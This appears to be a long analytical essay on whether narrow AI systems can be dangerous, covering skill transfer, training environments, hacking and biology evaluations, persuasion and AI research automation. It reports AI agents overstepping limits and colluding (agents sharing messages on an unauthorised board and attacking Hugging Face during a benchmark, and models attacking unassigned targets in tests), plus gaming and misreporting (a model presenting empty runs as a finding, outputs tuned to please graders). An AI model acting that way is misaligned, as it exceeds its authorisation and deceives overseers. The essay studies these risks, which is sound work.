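The test problems need to differ from the training problems in more than details. A developer could generate 10,000 small games with keys, doors and moving guards, train a model on them, and test it on an unpublished game. The layout would be new, but the model would have practised nearly every rule in it. Its score would rise whether or not it had become better at learning in general. To find out whether it had, testers would have to use whole kinds of game that were left out of training, or combine familiar rules in ways the developer did not anticipate, as Ning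 did with Witness. They would also have to write the test after training had finished, or at least keep it secret.

By this standard, nobody has shown strong transfer from reinforcement learning across distant fields. There is good evidence for weaker transfer, both from text pretraining to programming and from mathematics to related subjects in which the model already has some skill. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 might be the first strong case, because it learned unfamiliar games by experimenting, and learned them faster than most people. But nobody outside OpenAI can judge how unfamiliar those games were without seeing Astra's training record.

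## How much human work does a new task take?

When skill doesn't carry over to a new task, somebody has to supply the missing examples or practice. Premise 2 is that people do this for every new area. This is the easiest part of the critique to measure, because the work can be counted in hours and money.

Two computer scientists at Princeton University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil*, ranked the ways of getting a computer to do something on a "ladder of generality". A method stands higher on the ladder if a new task takes less human effort. The main rungs are:

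| Method | Work that disappeared | Work that remained for each new task |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Doing the calculation by hand | Designing and building a machine |
| Programmable computers | Building a new machine | Writing exact rules for every step |
| Machine learning | Writing most of the rules | Labelling examples and deciding which of their features matter |
| Deep learning | Choosing the features by hand | Labelling even more examples and designing a network |
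| Pretrained models | Labelling most of the examples | Fine-tuning on a smaller set |
| Pretrained models that follow instructions | Fine-tuning, for many tasks | Describing the task and checking the result |

Deep Blue belongs near the bottom of the ladder because it relied on special chips and hand-tuned rules about chess. Etzioni's 99 percent figure applies to the machine learning systems in the middle.

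Each step up the ladder moved human work from individual tasks to a stage that many tasks share, such as pretraining. Total human work in AI can therefore grow while the work needed to add one more task falls. Premise 2 depends on the work needed for one more task, so large budgets alone don't support it.

Even prompting has limits. The *Future of AI* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* makes the strong claim that prompts only retrieve and reapply small programs the model memorised in training. Researchers dispute this, but developers act as if it were partly true. When a model is bad at something valuable, they go back to supplying examples or practice.

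### The work that remains

Experts do some of this work. A doctor might write a realistic question from a patient with chest pain, a good answer, and a rubric, which is a list of points with marks for each. An answer might earn one mark for asking how long the pain has lasted and another for telling the patient when to call an ambulance. A grading program can then use the rubric to score thousands of attempts without the doctor.

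Other people build training environments. According to Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an entire supply chain of companies makes environments that teach models to do things like navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. For the Excel example, a supplier would have to:

1. set up a copy of the software, so that mistakes don't damage anyone's real accounts
2. write tasks of the right difficulty, because a model that always fails or always succeeds gets the same reward each time and learns nothing from it
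3. write a program that checks the finished spreadsheet
4. look for ways to cheat, such as typing in the expected total instead of calculating it

Public figures for this spending are patchy. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is more open than most about how many environments it uses. Its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training the model to act as an agent.

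The practice evidently improves models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its flagship models improved only through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

Harnesses take engineering too. Programmers get much more out of Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for software work, than from pasting code into a chat window, and Anthropic put serious effort into making it that good. Models may look useless in some other professions mainly because nobody has built an equivalent harness for them. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a general feature such as memory can add, but a harness for architects would also need drawing software and a way for the model to operate it.

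The last kind of work is fitting a system to a workplace. Somebody has to give it access to the right files, decide what it may do without permission, and explain the workplace's unwritten habits. Narayanan and Kapoor later made this part of a wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which predicted that organisations would take a long time to absorb even very capable AI. Specialist versions of models still seem to be worth making. In November 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, which did better on a legal benchmark than the general model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But by OpenAI's account, the general model's pass rate was already more than twice that of Claude Fable 5.2, so the configuration improved a system that could already do legal work without it.

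### Patel's argument

Patel thinks the environments are evidence that models lack people's ability to learn on the job. People pick up software at work, from a few mistakes and a colleague's corrections, rather than rehearsing every program they might one day use before they start. He argues that if models were about to learn this way, there would be no point in paying to train all these skills into them beforehand, and that if they aren't, AGI is not imminent.

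Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task would be different again. A custom training run for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new employee learns them all without one.

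Patel (2025) had reached this view partly through his own failures. By June of that year he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, and he found it hard to get humanlike labour out of the models because they didn't improve with feedback. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

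Training a skill in advance may be cheaper even if models learn far less efficiently than people, because a model has to learn the skill only once, while every human employee has to learn it separately. If a spreadsheet environment costs $500,000 and ten million people use the resulting model, the cost is five cents per user. This argument works for spreadsheets but not for the slides, because only one laboratory prepares them that way. Notes that a harness saves for later prompts may cover some of these local tasks, but only if the skill can be put into words.

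Models also build more and more of the environments. DeepSeek used an agent to generate its 1,827 general-purpose environments, including the tools, the tasks and the programs that checked the answers. People still designed that process, and it needs tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. But premise 2 is about teams, and a developer that can produce environments this way no longer needs a team for each one.

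A more speculative reply is that practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn, so that training skills in advance would lead to learning on the job rather than replace it. The results on transfer give this only weak support so far. In one case Anthropic has since reported, Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6 percent, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Outsiders can't tell how similar its other training was to these tasks.

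If each skill depended on its own environment, a new model should improve sharply at a few tasks and not at all at the rest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for such jumps in more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found few, and concluded that models mostly improve continuously and broadly. This is some evidence against the view that engineers add one narrow skill after another, but it doesn't refute Patel, because a developer that buys environments for hundreds of professions at once would also produce broad improvement.

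Patel leaves out a third option. A model could learn slowly and never improve on the job, yet still become competent at most kinds of work that many people do, because developers had paid once to train it in each common skill. He is probably right that such a model would be a poor replacement for the biologist.

### Why checkable work improves first

Developers can't buy every skill equally easily. Karpathy explained the difference in a post that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. With ordinary software, people can automate whatever they can specify as exact rules. With neural networks, they set an objective and let training search for a network that meets it, so what matters is whether a computer can verify the result. Karpathy described this as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something, and gave three conditions for the environment:

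- It must be resettable, so that the model can start again after each attempt.
- It must be efficient, so that the model can make a great many attempts.
- It must be rewardable, which means that an automatic process can score each attempt.

Fixing a bug meets all three conditions. The computer can restore the broken program for each attempt, and tests show within minutes whether the repair worked, so the model can easily make a thousand attempts. Running a marketing campaign meets none of them, since a campaign takes months, customers remember the last one, and nobody can be sure whether sales rose because of the advertising or the weather.

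This explains much of the jagged profile without reference to how clever the model is. Dubach's notes on a later talk, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, report Karpathy's view that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the developers put into the training mix. Models excel at skills that reinforcement learning covered and struggle with those far from their training data. His example was that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had put more chess into its training data. Karpathy still expects people to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

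Rubrics are a way to move work up that order. An essay has no correct answer, but a model can practise writing one if another model grades it against an expert's list of criteria. The model may learn to please the grader, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly but bad at working out what the user wanted. If he is right, somebody, usually the user, still has to supply the judgement that the rubric left out.

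### Freelance projects

The best public test of whether AI can do varied work without custom preparation is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in 2025. They collected 550 completed projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

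The AI agent gets the client's written brief and the same files that the freelancer had. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone, and another is to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

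| Agent | Automation rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The last four figures come from Anthropic's own table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't say who did the grading. The choice of grader matters because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an automatic judge gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 two to three times the scores that people did. The score for Fable 5.1 is close to the one that human evaluators gave Fable 5, so the table is probably not inflated that much. But the jump to 41.3 percent is large enough to need independent confirmation.

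A success on this test is strong evidence against premise 2 for that project, because nobody trained the agent for that particular job or wrote a special program for it. The Center for AI Safety did give the newer models a general harness, which included a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. People built this harness once for all categories, so it took little human work per project. We can't tell from the score how many environments the developers had bought for design or animation before the test began.

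Failures are harder to interpret. A video that needs ten minutes of editing and a corrupt file both count as zero, although the video would save a client nearly all the work and the corrupt file none. In the original tests, 45.6 percent of the failures involved poor quality and 35.7 percent incomplete work, with some projects in both groups. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, although finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the job. Each remaining project had a brief complete enough for someone to work from alone. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

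The time a project took people poorly predicted whether AI could do it. Models did no worse on longer projects, and perhaps slightly better. They could finish some digital art or programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Checking also takes human work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture that did not show the model and had been made with an image generator. To catch the fake, a checker had to open the model in the right software, which automatic judges do badly.

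### Work inside AI companies

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's attempt to automate some of its staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models, which a person who didn't know the subject could easily have believed.

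Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. In a later round, described in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), neither of those two models met the standard for an employee on the remaining tasks. The human work needed for a task can thus stay high until a model does it well enough that nobody has to repair the output, and then fall steeply.

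OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. This was the case even though the tasks were in AI research, the field OpenAI's staff know best. The figure doesn't distinguish a two-minute correction from an hour of rescue work. It also leaves out failed tasks, some of which people may have had to do themselves. Above all, it measures supervision during a task, which is separate from the work of adapting an AI to a new one.

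Jarred Sumner's port of Bun in July 2026 shows how much work by AI agents one person can supervise. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and porting a code base means rewriting it for a different language or system. About 50 agent workflows did the work under one engineer. A workflow is a planned series of steps, such as translating a file, running the tests and fixing whatever fails. A port on this scale would normally take a team a long time.

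However, the job suited AI unusually well. The old program defined what the new one had to do, so a computer could check each piece by comparing their behaviour, and Karpathy's three conditions all held. Sumner had also created Bun and knew it better than almost anyone. Somebody still had to plan the workflows for this one project, which is part of the work of adapting AI to a new task, even if agents helped. The port is good evidence that a single expert can replace a team where checking is automatic. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can take over a job that a manager can neither describe precisely nor test.

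Anthropic claims a more ambitious result. Hindustan Times reports that one of the company's engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that started up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and drivers for the disk and keyboard. The model had no old program to copy this time, but programmers have published many operating systems, along with source code and textbooks, so it had probably been trained on more material about the subject than any engineer at the company had studied.

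## Where have dangerous skills come from?

A model that can write an operating system has learned much of what it takes to break into one, whether or not anybody meant to teach it hacking. Dangerous skills in AI systems have had three origins:

- A skill can be a by-product of general improvement, as when a model that learned to write software turns out to be good at attacking it.
- Developers can deliberately train a general model in a particular field.
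- A specialist model can have the skill and almost nothing else.

If danger requires breadth, as premise 3 claims, a specialist model should never be a grave danger. Dangerous skills that arise as by-products fit the premise better, since they appear in broad systems. But they don't prove it, because a broad model may use only a few of its abilities to do the damage. A skill's origin also affects prevention, because a developer can decide not to train a model in virology, but by-products arise without anyone choosing to produce them.

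### Hacking

The best evidence comes from hacking, because testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second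 simulated network, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given the model access. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but can't say whether it could get past good defences. The 32 steps are also all computer work. A model needs a range of technical skills to finish them, but it doesn't need to persuade anyone, earn money or handle anything physical.

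Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute these skills to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made it better at repairing flaws. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

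Steady general improvement can produce a jump like this. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it has a 50 percent chance at each step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent, it succeeds about once in three. A developer who tracked only the success rate for whole attacks would see it stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly.

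Anthropic's account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the training data, and even if the company didn't "explicitly" train the skill, other training could have taught it indirectly. Public code includes many security fixes, and a model rewarded for fixing crashes also gets practice at finding their causes. Hacking meets Karpathy's three conditions for practice about as well as ordinary programming does, since a computer can restore the target after each attempt and immediately detect whether a break-in worked. A developer could therefore train the skill on purpose quite easily.

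AI models have improved at hacking about as fast as at programming, which supports Anthropic's account. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's broader set of software tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's hacking trend by a wide margin, whereas adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. So AI may have improved faster at hacking than at programming in general. Success rates multiplying across many steps could explain this, as could security training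 that Anthropic has not described. The comparison is rough, because both AISI's and METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure a model this strong.

Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, but its advantage at finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models could already find many. AISLE, a security company, claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations did rise to 262 percent above their 2025 level in May 2026, but Anthropic had offered its partners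 up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more because they searched more. A fairly weak system can evidently do part of a hacker's job, and somebody with other tools could do the rest.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra resembles Anthropic's. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity, and said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first that the company had made at this level. A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can do either of two things:

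- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI based its decision partly on tests in which experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, which is harder than taking over AISI's undefended networks. OpenAI was judging its own product, but had little reason to exaggerate a finding that delayed the release.

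Not all of Astra's general scores made the same jump. TNW reported that it initially scored level with its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index. This suggests that hacking skill depends more on the ability to program and work independently for long stretches than on breadth.

The overlap with programming also makes the skill hard to remove. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The user's purpose is often unclear, because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the weak point in a program.

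### A drug-discovery program

The clearest case of a dangerous skill in a specialist model comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had a program called MegaSyn that proposed molecules for new medicines. It used other models' predictions to favour molecules that would act on a disease target and penalise toxic ones. In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology. The researchers wrote that they had never thought about this before the invitation.

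To find out, they changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours. The list included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these nerve agents. It also included new molecules that the models predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published the result in 2022 without the operational details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed further details.

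MegaSyn is about as narrow as Deep Blue. It can't hold a conversation, order supplies or make a plan, and it had no goal of its own that could be corrupted. The researchers decided what to aim for and identified the known weapons in its output by checking it against public databases. A system therefore doesn't need breadth to have a skill that could contribute to mass killing.

But nobody made or tested any of the proposed molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program but did not establish how toxic its proposals were. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to make the substance, survive doing so, and find a way to use it. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control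 perspective*, add that familiar chemical weapons would be easier to use than new ones, because chemists already know how to make them. The program therefore excelled at proposing molecules, which was not the main obstacle to obtaining a weapon.

### Biological design tools and chatbots

In biology, specialist models and general chatbots pose different problems. Specialist design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, while chatbots learn biology from text, along with many other subjects.

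| | Specialist design model | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Sequences or structures with predicted properties | Explanations, plans and advice in ordinary language |
| Who can use it | Mostly people with training in biology and computing | Anyone who can type a question |
| What the user still needs | A purpose, a laboratory and the skill to test the results | A laboratory, practical skill and enough knowledge to notice mistakes |

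Design models can already produce things that work outside a computer. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues used Evo, a model of DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The project also relied on specialists to choose a well-studied virus as a template, train the model further and do the laboratory work.

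In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers should test these models before release, starting with the abilities that could lead to the largest outbreaks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. While such tools are useful mainly to experts, the lack of safeguards may matter less than it would for chatbots, but a general agent that can operate the tools would reduce the expertise required.

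General chatbots have done very well on written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would already have money and skilled staff. But it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

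Helping someone with no laboratory experience is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In it, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus used was a harmless research one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots, with the chatbots' safety filters switched off.

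Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to suggest that chatbots made people worse. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but even that result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

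The chatbots' knowledge helped less than their exam scores would suggest. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that a novice could not recognise as wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Four in ten chatbot users never showed the model a picture of their work.

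The trial can't rule out a useful amount of help. The planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the chatbot group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

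Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a whole project, so even participants who finished had not shown that they could do this alone. On the other hand, the trial may understate how much chatbots can help, because it used models from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. By October 2026, nobody had published a similar trial with that year's models. The result is good evidence that the chatbots' apparent breadth did not yet make a novice competent in a laboratory, but it is little guide to what a trained biologist could do with a newer model.

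### Does dangerous knowledge rise with general ability?

If every gain in general ability brought dangerous knowledge with it, developers could not make a model broader without making it more dangerous. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two were linked in models of that time. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a general score, then compared this score with its results on safety tests. One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Models with higher general scores also did much better on this exam.

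Like the general factor, the correlation may exist only because the training data covers every subject. If so, developers should be able to break the correlation by leaving some material out.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then did much worse on the exam's biology questions, with no noticeable loss of general ability. Extensive retraining on the missing material did not easily restore the knowledge, but the models could still use that material when it appeared in a prompt.

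A model can therefore have general ability without dangerous knowledge, at least if it is small. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from related subjects. Filtering also works better for facts about pathogens, which most users never need, than for hacking, because a model that had never read about software flaws would probably be a poor programmer. The correlation in Ren and colleagues' results is a good guide to what happens when developers do nothing to limit dangerous knowledge.

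### Persuasion

Persuasion seems to depend on both general improvement and deliberate training. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire, but winning one is still much easier than manipulating a government or a determined opponent over several years.

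An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in conversations about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model larger. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

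A system that knew only rhetorical tricks would have had little information to give, so the political persuader needs broad knowledge first. A developer or user can then make it considerably more dangerous with modest extra work. Someone who tracked only general ability would miss this second step.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents used their hacking skills to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company that nobody had assigned them as a target. OpenAI was testing them at the time on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

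METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents needed the skill to break into a real organisation's computers. They also had to share what they learned and understand their situation well enough to see that information outside the test might help them. That last ability resembles a modest form of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. They did not have to persuade or pay anyone, handle anything physical, or support themselves for months, which are some of the abilities a savant system might lack.

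The agents in the incident ran on language models with broad knowledge, so it can't show that a narrow system could have done the same. Still, it shows that an unauthorised attack may use only a small part of that knowledge. It is also some evidence for the collusion that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues feared, although they imagined specialists with different skills. These agents were similar and were all working on the same kind of test.

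The agents acted against their operators' wishes, which meets half of the definition of loss of control, but people could still stop them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. Nothing suggests that the agents could have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents' work, which is still worrying because a system trying to copy itself elsewhere could do a lot in that time. The failure was partly human, since OpenAI had put the agents in a hacking test without isolating them properly. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about the tests and training runs in which developers work with their most capable models.

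OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, with the benchmark's hardest tasks and tempting targets nearby. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. On that evidence, a model could become better at hacking and less likely to misuse the skill. AISI's results from a different simulation, which TNW reported in September, were less encouraging. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Astra's restraint in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's, and its greater skill may have let it complete attacks that Sol would have failed to finish.

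## Could strength in AI research supply the missing abilities?

Skill at AI research is unusual because it can be used to build other AI systems with abilities that the researcher lacks. A savant system that excelled at it might therefore not remain a savant for long, which is why Bostrom put this skill first on his list of superpowers. If he was right, premise 2 would fail, because people would no longer be the ones adapting AI to each new area. Premise 3 would also be much less reassuring, because a narrow system could be close to acquiring the breadth that danger requires.

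### Good's argument, and a version for savants

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1966. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

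Good's machine is better than people at everything from the start, so his argument as it stands doesn't cover savants. But the step from one design to the next uses only the machine's skill at design, so that skill might be enough without others, such as poetry or diplomacy.

An online commenter argued in 2010 that strength in AI research would supply the missing abilities, because an AI system that could program as well as a person could write a program for whatever it was bad at. People can write a special-purpose program for any well-specified problem, as they did with Deep Blue and with software that evolves antenna designs. Human engineers spent years on some of these tools, but a machine might do the same work in minutes.

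The commenter's third example was Emily Howell, a program that composes music. Another participant objected that Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, but nobody had stated a problem in composition that Emily Howell solved better than human composers. The objection applies to many of the abilities a savant might lack. For example, a programmer who can't define success at winning over a hostile parliament can't write a program that achieves it or set up the automatic scoring that reinforcement learning needs.

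The argument also rests on the unstated premise that AI research takes few abilities besides programming. Researchers also have to choose a question worth answering, decide what result would settle it, notice when an approach has failed, and obtain data and computing power. So it matters which abilities the savant lacks. A system that couldn't read clocks might fix that in an afternoon by generating thousands of pictures of clocks and training on them. Fixing an inability to tell promising ideas from hopeless ones would be harder, because the system would need that very judgement to recognise a good remedy.

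Drexler argued that AI research could be automated with many specialised tools, without a general agent or any system that rewrites itself. One tool could then make up for abilities another lacked, but a person or some system would still have to supply the judgement.

### How missing abilities limit the gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other 10 days stay as they were, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9.2 times faster. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the project takes 50.5 days and is only about twice as fast. In general:

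speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if that share took no time, the project would be only 10 times faster in the first case and twice as fast in the second. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

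The calculation assumes that somebody still has to do the slow part in the old way, which is often false. A system that is bad at one step may be able to skip it. A company can have a second model review the code, accept more mistakes in software that matters less, or shift its effort to projects with little slow work. The port of Bun went quickly partly because the old program provided an automatic check on the new one.

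Other delays are harder to avoid. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a trial of whether a drug prolongs life has to last long enough for some patients to die. Large training runs take weeks or months. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites evidence that many past improvements in AI methods helped mainly at large scale. A brilliant automated researcher might therefore have to wait for computing power before its best ideas were useful. It would also need judgement, because a thousand quick experiments are little help if it can't pick out the important result.

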